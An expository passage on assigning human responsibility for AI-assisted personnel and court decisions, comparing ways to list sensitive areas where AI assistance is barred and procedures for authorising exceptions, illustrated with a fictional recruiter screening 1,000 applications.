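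A newer experiment on hiring raises a similar doubt. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to preselect job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. They told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, warned others that the system could make errors, and gave a third group only general information. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. The warning about errors increased checking, but the message about responsibility didn't.

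The newer study only told participants that they were responsible, which is weaker than making them expect to explain themselves, so it doesn't exactly repeat the cockpit study. The warning may have worked because it gave participants something definite to look for. But a warning isn't a complete remedy, since professionals in the European experiment discriminated despite one. Although a reader can find a wrong date by comparing it with the CV, she can't find a bias by looking at one applicant.

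Other recent evidence is thin. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) studied 40 people working alongside an AI. Its main result concerned sharing resources rather than catching errors, so it has little bearing on a recruiter with a ranked list.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of experiments, concluded that people think more critically if they know in advance that they'll have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the decision and not only in the result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say that instead. A recruiter who reports to the manager who bought the software may therefore find it safest to agree with the software.

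The evidence supports naming a decision-maker, but only if she also knows what kinds of mistakes the tool makes and expects to explain some of her decisions to someone who knows the job and has no stake in the tool. A line in her job description about responsibility probably won't, on its own, change how she reads a CV.

### Blame without control

The most serious objection to naming a person is that she may become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that in highly automated systems the nearest human can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

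One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, but the people who designed the control panel and the training had left the operators poorly equipped to understand what was happening.

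The invented recruiter could end up in the same position. Suppose she has 54 seconds per application, rejects a strong candidate whom the software ranked 700th, and the candidate wins a discrimination claim. The employer can then point out that the assignment gave her full authority to invite anyone, even though she had too little time to use it.

Blame can move upwards as well as downwards. After the invented football match, the heaviest consequences fell on the chief constable, who hadn't run the search. Sometimes nobody takes the blame. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes research in which users seemed less responsible for racial bias when they had input from AI. A recruiter might therefore escape criticism she deserves by pointing to the ranking. An organisation that hasn't settled who is responsible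 for what can't predict who will be blamed, or whether anyone will.

The best approach is to match each person's responsibility to what they control. The named decision-maker answers for whether she read the file, weighed it fairly and gave her honest reasons. The system owner answers for choosing and testing the tool, for its settings and for telling users about known faults. Senior management answers for the number of cases, the deadlines and the targets, which only it can change. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* makes clear that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses people's data even when it gives AI more freedom to act.

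The organisation can ask who could have prevented a particular error with the means they had. If a summary includes a dismissal that never happened and the recruiter had time to check the CV, she shares responsibility with the system owner. If the software matched an applicant to someone else's criminal record and the recruiter had no way to see the mistake, the system owner is responsible. If she rejected someone in 54 seconds because the employer allowed her no more time, senior management is responsible.

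If responsibility is divided like this, applicants could be sent from one person to the next. The decision-maker should therefore remain the first to explain the outcome, including any part she couldn't control. She also needs to be able to refuse to sign. Signing becomes a real choice if she can pause the work when she lacks the time or the evidence, and her employer can't punish her for it. The Platform Work Directive offers a partial model. It protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal and discipline for doing that job, which includes overriding the system.

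### A sample assignment

The fictional employer has decided that a person will read all 1,000 applications. The assignment below is for its recruiter, Helen Marsh. She and her colleagues are also fictional.

| Item | What the assignment provides |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to invite each applicant to interview |
| Named decision-maker | Helen Marsh, for every application |
| Authority | She may invite or reject anyone, whatever the software's score, without approval or extra forms |
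| Competence | She has recruited for this kind of work for six years and knows the software's common mistakes |
| File | She reads the full application and may contact the applicant about anything unclear |
| Time | Five minutes per application, or about 83 hours: 17 working days at five hours a day |
| Deputy | Colin Reeve, who has the same authority, training and time; if both are away, applications wait |
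| Handover | Reeve reads unfinished applications afresh; Marsh's name stays on those she has decided |
| Explaining decisions | Marsh explains a few decisions each week to a senior recruiter who had no part in buying the software |
| System owner | The recruitment systems manager answers for testing, settings and warnings about faults |
| Senior management | The HR director answers for staffing, deadlines and targets |
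| Right to pause | Marsh may stop if she lacks time or evidence, and the HR director has to respond within two days |

Marsh is accountable for who gets interviewed, but not for the hiring manager's choice among them. The hiring manager needs a separate assignment for that decision.

The five-minute figure is a guess until the employer times some readers. If 1,500 people apply, Marsh will need 25 working days instead of 17. The HR director can then move the interviews back or assign 500 of the applications to Reeve, whose name then goes on those. If the director does neither, Marsh can use her right to pause, and the director will have to explain the delay.

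## Listing the sensitive areas where AI may not assist

Helen Marsh has the time and authority to disagree with the ranking software, but she sees its scores, and they may still influence her. For some decisions, an organisation may want the decision-maker to work without any score, summary or draft. It can list these as sensitive areas, where AI may not assist unless a designated body has expressly authorised it. The organisation then loses whatever help the tool would have provided, so each entry on the list needs a reason.

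### Reasons for barring assistance

The risk of a grave or irreversible mistake is, on its own, a weak reason to ban AI from a decision. An employer that notices in time can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist, but a court can't give a child back the months she was wrongly kept from her parents. People make grave mistakes too, though, and if a tool reduces them, the seriousness of the decision is an argument for using it.

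A ban is easier to justify if the person affected also has little chance of challenging the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that recruitment tools are treated strictly partly because employers, not applicants, hold most of the information and power. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the software scored her or anyone else. By contrast, an employee whose expenses claim is wrongly rejected can produce the receipt, so the error will probably be found.

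An organisation may also list an area because it knows its reviewers don't catch the tool's mistakes. Participants in the American hiring experiment mostly followed even severely biased recommendations, and a manager in Victoria signed off a child protection report that contradicted itself. If review is this weak, the only dependable way to avoid the tool's errors is not to use it. If reviewers later get more time or better training, the organisation should reconsider the entry.

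Sometimes an organisation owes people the judgement of another person. An employee accused of misconduct explains herself to a manager and expects him to consider whether he believes her. If he adopts a program's estimate of her honesty, he hasn't done that, even if the estimate is right. This is the most disputed of the reasons, since an innocent employee might well prefer an accurate program to an attentive manager who gets it wrong. It applies best to decisions that blame or punish someone and is hard to extend to sorting 1,000 applications.

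Even where people are owed a human judgement, an organisation need not ban AI assistance. The University of Westminster requires humans to make decisions about student welfare, academic misconduct and assessment outcomes, and the person who makes a decision must be able to defend it. But the university accepts that AI can support professional judgement. An organisation that wants to ban this support too needs to believe that it would weaken the judgement, and the evidence for that is better for rankings and recommendations than for aids such as transcripts.

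### Listing by subject

The simplest list names areas of work, such as recruitment, discipline or admissions. Staff can tell at once whether they are working on a dismissal, so they can follow the rule without legal advice.

The University of Essex's *Use of AI tools to support business processes* bars staff from using AI tools for "decisions relating to individuals", such as admissions, recruitment, promotions and performance management. Elsewhere, the guidance lets staff use approved tools to support and inform decision-making. The two provisions are consistent if AI may inform a general decision, such as how to improve a service, but not a decision about a particular person.

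The item on decisions about individuals probably also covers decisions that a person makes with AI's help. A separate item already bars using AI without human judgement, so this one would add almost nothing if it only barred AI from making the final choice about an individual.

Sheffield Hallam University's *Policy for the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the same structure. Staff must not use AI for decisions without human supervision, and must not use it at all for decisions about student and staff recruitment and assessment. Again, the second rule makes sense only if it bars supervised use too.

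Neither document explains whether summarising a CV counts as using AI for a decision. A recruiter who asks for a summary and then makes her own choice could honestly believe she had complied. An organisation that wants to ban assistance should therefore name the kinds it means: scoring, ranking, recommending, summarising and drafting. *Principles for use of artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026 by the UCU, the main British union for university staff, is looser still. It opposes using AI to make hiring decisions and calls for meaningful human oversight of decisions about staff and students, which still allows a good deal of assistance.

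Essex's definition of AI creates another gap because it excludes robotic process automation, in which software follows set rules to repeat a task without human involvement. A program that rejected every applicant without a certain exam grade would therefore fall outside the guidance, and the university would need another policy to hold someone accountable for the program's decisions.

A list by subject also misses sensitive decisions that go by another name. An employer that bars AI from "performance management" may still let software assign shifts based on workers' punctuality, even though this affects their pay. Yet a ban on AI in "recruitment" covers harmless work such as sending interview reminders.

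### Listing by effect

A list defined by effect bars AI assistance with any decision that could seriously affect someone, whatever the organisation calls it. The ICO's test for significant decisions, described earlier, works this way and would cover the shifts.

The European Commission's draft similarly treats an omission, such as not promoting someone, as an employment decision if it materially affects the worker's position. Day-to-day arrangements, such as when someone takes lunch during a shift, don't count. But the Commission warns that allocating tasks can shape a career, because complex or visible work can lead to promotion while repetitive work can prevent it.

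This last example shows why effects are hard to judge one at a time. A single dull assignment harms nobody, but two years of them may keep someone from being promoted. A manager who considers each assignment separately will never find a serious effect. Staff also have to predict the effect, and those keen to use a tool have a reason to predict a small one.

### Listing by type of data

An organisation can instead keep AI away from certain information, such as health records. This is the easiest kind of rule to enforce with technology, because IT staff can block a tool's access to a folder.

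France's 1978 data protection law, whose final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), used such a list for computer records. Article 31 banned storing data that revealed someone's racial origins, political, philosophical or religious opinions, or union membership, unless the person had expressly agreed. Churches, unions and similar groups could keep computerised lists of their own members. The government could make other exceptions in the public interest, but only if the new data protection commission proposed or approved them.

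Anyone who lists sensitive types of data has to guess which facts people will misuse, and this list was incomplete from the start. It left out health data, as the French legal scholar Bourcier points out, and lawmakers added data about people's sexual morals only in 1992.

A data list is also a poor guide to how much a decision matters. A CV may contain no sensitive data, yet a bad ranking can still lose the applicant a job. Ordinary facts can also reveal sensitive ones, such as when a gap in employment reflects an illness. A data list therefore protects privacy better than it protects the quality of a decision. It works best alongside another list. Essex has one, and also restricts the use of AI on confidential and personal information.

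### Listing by stage of work

A decision usually involves gathering evidence, assessing it and giving reasons. A list organized by stage bars AI from some of these steps and allows it elsewhere. This suits courts because much of their work is administrative.

Article 2 of the 1978 French law barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies making such decisions could use a profile, but not as the only basis. French lawmakers thus distinguished automated decisions from assisted ones, and prohibited both in court when the decision involved assessing behaviour.

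Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which a committee of the National Assembly adopted, restated both rules in modern terms. Under the rule for courts, a French judge probably couldn't base a bail decision on the kind of risk score that American judges use. But the rule covers only profiling, so it wouldn't stop the judge from reading an AI summary of the evidence.

India's Kerala High Court went further in July 2025, when it issued a policy for the state's district judges and the staff who assist them. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) quotes its central rule, which bars using AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment". The Punjab and Haryana High Court had earlier used ChatGPT when deciding a bail application, prompting a heated dispute about accountability. The Kerala policy makes judges fully responsible for the content and integrity of their judgments, according to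 Storyboard18.

BOOM's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide* reports that Kerala's courts may still use AI tools approved by the High Court or the Supreme Court for supervised administrative work, and must document their use. The British tax judge Christopher McNall used Copilot to summarise the parties' documents for a ruling. This would probably have broken the Kerala policy, because such summaries help a judge reach findings, even if he checks every one.

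In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that they would not accept reports whose narrative an officer had written with AI's help. They had seen an otherwise good AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. Officers certify that their reports are true, and months later an officer may remember little beyond what the report contains. The prosecutors did not rule out accepting such reports once the tools became more reliable.

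Neither King County's rule nor Kerala's is enough on its own. King County's keeps AI out of police reports, but a prosecutor may still use software to decide whom to charge. Under Kerala's rule, judges can't use AI to reach a decision, though they may still rely on a police report that AI drafted.

The boundary between stages can also be vague. Australia's Attorney-General's Department stated in May 2026 that its use of AI is "confined to non‑decision making activities". Those activities include outlining options, risks and considerations for staff, and the department also uses AI in compliance and fraud detection. People must approve any output that could affect a member of the public. But an official who chooses among three AI-drafted options may never think of a fourth. The department was only describing its own practice, but an employer that copied the phrase into its rules could permit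 almost every kind of assistance short of the final choice.

### Ten tasks under four rules

The invented employer tries out all four kinds of list on its personnel work. It drafts these rules:

- By subject: no AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal.
- By effect: no AI where its output could affect whether someone gets or keeps a job, or how much they earn.
- By data: no AI on information about health, ethnicity, religion or union membership.
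- By stage: no AI for selecting or summarising evidence about a person, assessing that evidence or writing the reasons.

| Task | Subject | Effect | Data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1,000 applications | Barred | Barred | Usually allowed | Barred |
| Summarise each CV for Marsh | Barred | Barred | Usually allowed | Barred |
| Draft a job advertisement from a manager's list of requirements | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
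| Arrange interview times | Barred | Allowed | Barred if an applicant mentions a disability | Allowed |
| Check electricians' licences against an official register | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Unclear |
| Allocate shifts using punctuality records | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Summarise sickness absences for a review meeting | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Find the company's rules on lateness for a disciplinary case | Barred | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
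| Transcribe a disciplinary hearing | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Unclear |
| Correct the grammar of a dismissal letter | Barred | Unclear | Barred if the letter mentions illness | Unclear |

No task gets the same result under all four rules. The subject rule allows the shifts and the sickness summary, which can do real harm, and blocks the advertisement and the interview times, which mostly can't. The data rule usually allows the ranking, because most CVs contain nothing on its list, but it could stop software from arranging a sign language interpreter. The effect and stage rules come closest to what the employer wants, but they leave the most for staff to interpret.

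The Commission's draft, though written for a different purpose, helps with some of the unclear cases. It treats checking a professional accreditation against an official register as a narrow task, provided the tool only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and staff follow up any problems. The follow-up matters because an electrician who has changed her surname may not match the register, and would lose the job if nobody phoned her.

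The Commission accepts that a tool may supply an official with relevant laws and internal guidance if it doesn't analyse the case. A manager can therefore ask for the company's rules on lateness. If he uploads the employee's file and asks which rules she broke, he is asking the tool to assess her.

The transcript is harder to classify because it becomes evidence. Software that drops the word "not" from the employee's account may turn a denial into a confession. The employer could allow transcription if it keeps the recording and gives the employee a copy of the transcript to correct.

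Using AI to correct the grammar of a dismissal letter looks harmless, since the manager has already decided. The Commission describes a similar case in which managers finish their promotion reports, a writing assistant makes the language clearer, and the managers check the result. The Commission considers this low-risk because the assistant doesn't change any outcome or add content.

A dismissal letter has to be exact. Suppose the manager writes "You did not attended the meeting on 4 May" and the software changes it to "You refused to attend the meeting on 4 May". The grammar is now correct, but the employer has accused the employee of defiance when she may have been ill. She could quote that sentence at an employment tribunal. The employer can bar tools that rewrite whole paragraphs and still allow a spelling and grammar checker that marks each error and changes it only if the manager accepts,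 which is much safer.

### Lists that restrict AI without banning it

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, these uses include filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring performance. Organisations may still use AI for all of these if the systems meet the Act's requirements.

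The Act bans a shorter list of practices outright. One is emotion recognition in workplaces and education, which has been illegal since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Medical and safety uses are exempt. An employer that bars ranking software altogether therefore goes beyond what EU law requires.

Under the draft guidelines, having a person make the final choice does not remove a system from Annex III, because human review doesn't change the system's purpose. A tool is covered if it appreciably influences the process, for example by putting some applications ahead of others.

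Article 6(3) provides a way out for systems that don't materially influence a decision. The company that supplies the system can treat it as not high-risk if it is intended for one of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as arranging interviews;
- improving the result of a finished human activity, such as polishing a completed report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
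- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. The tool can qualify if it analyses anonymised records of past hiring, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Software that writes a job description from a human's list of tasks and qualifications can qualify for the exception, but not if it invents the qualifications, because it then helps determine who will be able to get the job. A supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the job and a third ranks the results, the Commission would judge all three together.

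Suppliers assess their own systems, which gives them an incentive to claim the exception. They must record their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, where customers can look it up. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty in this year's amendments, but lawmakers kept it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. Regulators can also reclassify a system and penalise a supplier that mislabelled it to avoid the rules.

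The Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer that buys ranking software in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without the high-risk requirements applying.

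The US federal government classifies AI mainly by effect. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal, unless they obtain a waiver. The term "principal basis" leaves a loophole, because a caseworker who considers a risk score along with four other facts can maintain that the score was not one, even if it changed her mind. The Commission's threshold of appreciable influence is harder to avoid.

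AI developers set their own conditions for customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review output in several high-risk fields, including employment, but only where the output went to consumers. Both policies allowed AI to assist as long as a person was involved. Developers revise these terms regularly, so an employer should check the current ones. A rejected applicant would struggle to enforce the terms, because they are a contract between the developer and its customer.

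### Lost accuracy, hidden use and built-in AI

A ban can make decisions worse. In the bail research, most judges in one large American city made worse choices than the algorithm when they overrode it. An employer that bars a good tool from recruitment may reject better applicants without ever finding out.

The employer can at least estimate how many strong applicants it misses because of the ban. Once it has filled the posts, it could run the software on anonymised copies of the old applications and read some of those that the software ranked highly but Marsh rejected. The comparison would be incomplete, because the employer can't know how the people it rejected would have performed. But if Marsh rereads the applications and agrees that she missed several strong applicants, the employer has a reason to reconsider the ban.

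Banning AI can also prolong delays, which can be severe in courts. India has more than 50 million pending cases, and clearing them at the current pace would take over 300 years, according to a report cited in The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about?*. Someone who waits ten years for a careful human judgment has also suffered an injustice. The Leaflet suggests that speech-to-text tools could relieve judges and staff of slow manual work. A ban limited to certain stages of court work can still allow these tools, but a ban on AI in all court work would lose the time they could save without making the judgments any more human.

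Staff may also ignore a ban without their employer noticing. The Victorian child protection department knew little about how its staff used AI tools before it had to bar the tools. Hidden use can be worse than permitted use, because an employee may upload confidential files to a personal account and can't ask a colleague to check a summary she isn't supposed to have.

Essex warns staff that breaking its guidance may lead to disciplinary action. That may deter some people from using AI, but it may also deter those who have used it from admitting a mistake. Workload matters at least as much. Marsh can comply with a ban on AI summaries if she has five minutes per application, but with only 54 seconds she could not, and she would be tempted to use one secretly. The employer should also provide an approved tool for the tasks it allows, and treat staff who promptly admit a mistake more leniently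 than those who hide one.

AI built into ordinary software poses a different problem, because staff may use it without meaning to. Sheffield Hallam acknowledges that it wrote its policy mainly for AI as a separate tool, and promises to update it as AI becomes part of other products. The February 2024 version was due for review that August. Essex's approved tools include Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Word and Outlook. A manager writing a rejection letter may therefore have the barred assistance available in the same program, through a tool the university has approved.

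A list of banned products can go out of date whenever a supplier adds a summary button in a routine update, so the employer needs to write its ban in terms of what a feature does. For example, searching CVs for the word "electrician" is allowed, but sorting the results by suitability is ranking and is barred, even if the button is labelled "most relevant". The employer can switch off barred features for personnel staff and require suppliers to give notice of new features. Some barred features will still get through, so staff need to know whom to tell when an unexpected summary appears at the top of a file.

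After working through its ten tasks, the invented employer combines the four kinds of list:

| Part of the rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Areas covered | Recruitment, promotion, pay, shift allocation, absence reviews, discipline and dismissal, and any other decision that could cost someone their job or a substantial part of their pay |
| Barred assistance | Scoring, ranking or recommending people; selecting or summarising evidence about them; writing or rewriting the reasons for a decision |
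| Permitted tasks | Drafting advertisements from a manager's requirements; arranging interviews; finding general company rules; checking licences, if a person follows up every failed match; transcribing hearings, if the employer keeps the recording; marking spelling and grammar errors for the writer to accept or reject |
| Extra limit on data | No information about health, ethnicity, religion or union membership in any of these tools, except access needs for an interview and whatever people say in a recorded hearing |
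| Doubtful cases | Barred until the HR director has answered in writing |

Listing the subjects makes it easy to recognise when the rule applies, and the reference to jobs and pay covers decisions the list leaves out. Because the rule also lists permitted tasks, staff don't have to ask before using AI for routine work such as sending a calendar invitation. The HR director can decide whether the rule covers a task, but can't permit one that it bars.

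The list also covers the ranking software Marsh uses, because it scores applicants. The employer has to switch it off before she opens the first of the 1,000 applications, unless someone with the power to authorise its use does so.

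## Authorising an exception

The invented employer's list bars AI summaries of job applications, but the recruitment team wants to use them. If the employer has no way to consider the request, it may lose a useful tool, or staff may use one secretly. Express authorisation lets the employer allow some uses of AI in a sensitive area without allowing them all.

### What an express authorisation contains

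An authorisation is express if it has these seven elements:

- **A designated body.** Staff know in advance who can grant permission, so a friendly manager can't do it by email.
- **One stated use.** "Support recruitment" could cover almost anything, whereas "summarise applications that the recruiter has already read" could not.
- **One exact tool.** The permission names the product, version, licence and settings, because a different version may make different mistakes.
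- **Named data.** It lists the information that the tool may process.
- **Conditions.** These include who checks the output and what would make the organisation stop.
- **An expiry date.** The ban returns on that date unless the body renews the permission.
- **A written record.** It sets out the evidence, the reasons and any disagreement, so that anyone who later challenges the use can see what the body knew.

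General approval of a tool doesn't meet this standard. An IT department that approves an AI assistant has usually checked whether it is secure and what the supplier does with uploaded files. An assistant can pass both checks and still leave a professional exam out of an applicant's summary, so permission to use it for email doesn't extend to CVs.

### One college's procedure

The National College of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, approved on 11 August 2026, includes most of these elements. Each approval covers only the named product, version, licence tier, configuration, integrations, purpose and types of data, so paying for a better tier doesn't extend it.

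Suppose a lecturer wants software to suggest marks for essays. She sends a request through the IT helpdesk, and the ticket becomes the formal record. In the request, she describes the need, the users, the data, the risks, the exact tool and the proposed controls, and names an accountable owner, who has the duties of a system owner. The owner screens the proposal for data protection problems before anyone uses the tool, and completes a full impact assessment if the risk to people is likely to be high. Later he keeps the logs, nominates trained people to oversee the tool and monitors it for bias.

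The IT team then assesses security, the data protection officer advises on privacy and procurement staff examine the supplier's terms. An AI governance committee coordinates their work and records the decision. Under the policy, neither a helpdesk ticket nor IT's agreement to install something counts as the committee's approval.

The EU's AI Act may class marking as a high-risk use. Under the policy, general tool approval is "not sufficient" for such uses. The committee must approve the system after a documented review before anyone buys, pilots or deploys it, and high-risk academic uses also need approval from the Academic Council. Including pilots is sensible because a pilot on real essays could change a student's mark.

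The procedure is less clear for high-risk uses outside teaching, such as recruiting staff. One part of the policy has the committee approve these uses, but the table of roles has it escalate them or make recommendations to senior leaders and the Academic Council. Someone asking to use a recruitment tool might not know who makes the final decision.

If the lecturer succeeds, the college enters the tool in a register, along with its version, purpose, owner, conditions, review date, the people it affects and the reasons for its risk classification. Any material change to the provider, model, configuration, data or purpose requires a new evaluation. The college also reviews each tool at least once a year, but a review date is weaker than an expiry date because the approval continues if nobody does the review. Review dates can also be wrong. The policy itself is meant to be reviewed every six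 months, but its version table schedules the next review for August 2027.

Nobody may use AI to infer emotions in education or at work unless the law permits it for medical or safety reasons and the college has expressly approved it. The committee therefore can't authorise software that detects boredom in students' faces during lectures, however useful a lecturer finds it. A medical tool that the law allows would still need the college's express approval.

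It is too early to tell how strictly the committee will apply the policy, which is new and states that the college "will establish" the committee.

### A regulator's exception for its own staff

An approval at the National College of Ireland permits the use of AI in a piece of work, while the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, can let its own staff use AI output without a human check. The ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) requires a person to review every AI output unless the Data, AI and Automation Programme Board agrees otherwise. The board must consider the risks to users, to the people whose data the tool processes and to the quality of the ICO's work. It might agree, for example, where an error would have little impact or where staff have documented other safeguards.

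The board can't authorise an exception that lets software make significant decisions freely. The policy allows solely automated decisions only in less serious matters and refers doubtful cases to the ICO's guidance and to lawyers. The law also overrides the policy.

To propose a use, staff complete a short screening form and then a full specification. The specification covers how accurate the output must be, what people will need explained to them and how the ICO will measure any benefit. Each proposal also needs an equality impact assessment. The board logs its decisions internally. If a tool significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public, staff must also record it under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British government's scheme for publishing how public bodies use algorithms.

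The weakness is that the board that grants exceptions also checks compliance with the policy. An organisation copying this arrangement should have someone else audit the exceptions.

### Permission by law

The original version of a New York State Senate bill, from June 2023, would have barred state agencies from using automated decision-making in public services, or where it affected people's legal rights, unless the use was "specifically authorized in law". This would have left exceptions to legislators, who would have debated and decided them in public and would not themselves have saved time by allowing automation. But passing a law is slow, and a law that named one version of a product could be out of date within months.

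The legislature dropped this wording before it passed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, in December 2024. It let each agency decide for itself, provided that trained people with the power to change decisions kept reviewing the system. The agency had to test the system for accuracy, bias, security risks and foreseeable misuse, and at least one person responsible for the human review had to sign the assessment.

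The agency would then have sent the assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before using the system, and published it with an explanation of any redactions. The act did not give these politicians a veto. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced.

These rules never bound any agency. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that the state repealed the review and assessment requirements before they took effect, restored them in December 2025 for all levels of government, and repealed them again in February 2026. The institute is a think tank that opposes the act's job protections for public employees, but the text of the repeal (New York State Senate, 2026) supports this part of its account.

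The job protections remain, as do an inventory of AI systems and a duty to list the automated tools used in employment decisions. Local bodies must publish such a list only "to the extent feasible". New Yorkers may therefore learn that an agency uses a hiring tool without seeing any evidence that it works.

### Permission by waiver

Under memo M-25-21, a US federal agency can waive one or more safeguards for high-impact AI, such as human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer makes the decision, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

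The agency must report each waiver to the White House budget office, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. It must also tell the public about the waiver and give a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Outsiders can therefore usually see more of an agency's waivers than of a company's exceptions.

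The choice of decision-maker is harder to defend, because the official who can remove the safeguards on AI also has the job of promoting it. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

### Permission by central review

Microsoft sends sensitive uses to a specialist team. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers: a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. The team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft doesn't allow staff to deploy AI at all for uses in restricted categories.

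The reviewers include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. They advise the product team, which tests for the risks they identify, and can set requirements. The public sees totals and selected case studies but not how many proposals the team refused. Microsoft has claimed it declined to build some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

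One case study closely resembles the invented employer's request. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report from the findings she has recorded. It is off by default, and she must review and approve each draft before it can enter a patient's record. Microsoft tested each release for invented findings and missing details, then gave the tool to more than 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports before the wider launch.

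By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged. That figure doesn't measure how many drafts were right, because a tired radiologist may accept a wrong one. But the radiologist has at least examined the scan herself, unlike a recruiter who reads a summary instead of an application.

Microsoft also uses AI to summarise the queries employees send to its human resources staff. According to the 2026 report, the system increased cases handled by 20%, but the report gives no error rate for the summaries. A body deciding whether to allow summaries in recruitment would need that error rate more than the productivity figure.

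### A trial of application summaries

The recruitment systems manager at the invented employer asks to have AI summarise all 1,000 applications. Helen Marsh would spend one minute on each summary instead of five on each application, which would cut her reading from about 83 hours to 17. The HR director can't approve this, so the request goes to a panel of the finance director, the company's lawyer and an elected employee representative.

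The panel first asks for a trial. Two people from outside the recruitment team compare AI summaries of 200 past applications with the originals. They count a summary as materially wrong if the mistake could affect whether the applicant gets an interview. They find 12 such summaries, or 6%.

Another 200 applications would probably have given a slightly different result. The 95% interval, a range of true error rates reasonably consistent with the trial, is about 3.5% to 10%. Among 1,000 applicants, about 60 would have materially wrong summaries, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 100. This estimate assumes that the new applications resemble the old ones and that the checkers found every error. Omissions are hard to spot, so the true rate may be higher.

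The type of error matters as much as the number. Suppose eight of the 12 errors made the applicant look weaker and four made the applicant look stronger. The manager suggests that Marsh read the full application whenever a summary looks promising. She would then catch most of the errors that favoured applicants but few of those that hurt them, because she would not open most of those applications. At the trial's rate, the tool would make about 40 of the 1,000 applicants look weaker than they are.

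Marsh could check every summary against its application, but at six minutes or more each, that would take at least 100 hours, which is longer than she would need without the tool.

The panel should also find out how often Marsh misses something important when she spends five minutes on an application. If she does so in 10% of applications, compared with the tool's 6%, that would be a reason to use both, since they may miss different things, but it wouldn't justify leaving 1,000 applications unread.

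The panel refuses the request but authorises a narrower use. Marsh will read every application herself and mark roughly the best 100 for comparison. The tool can then draft the short note she would normally write on each of these. About six of the 100 drafts are likely to be materially wrong, but she will have just read the applications and can correct them. If a note takes her three minutes to write, the tool saves her five hours at most, less the time she spends on corrections.

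| Element | What the panel authorises |
|---|---|
| Body | The panel, with no member from recruitment or HR |
| Use | Drafting notes on applications that Marsh has read and marked for comparison; no scores, rankings or recommendations |
| Tool | The product, model version, settings and instructions used in the trial |
| Data | The CV and application form; if either mentions health, ethnicity, religion or union membership, Marsh writes the note herself |
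| Conditions | Marsh marks the application before she sees a draft, corrects the draft with the application open, and logs every material error |
| Stopping rule | She stops using the tool if she finds more than 10 material errors, or if the supplier changes the model |
| Expiry | The day the employer fills the 10 posts, or after three months if that is sooner |
| Record | The trial results, the panel's reasons and any dissent, open to staff and to applicants who ask |

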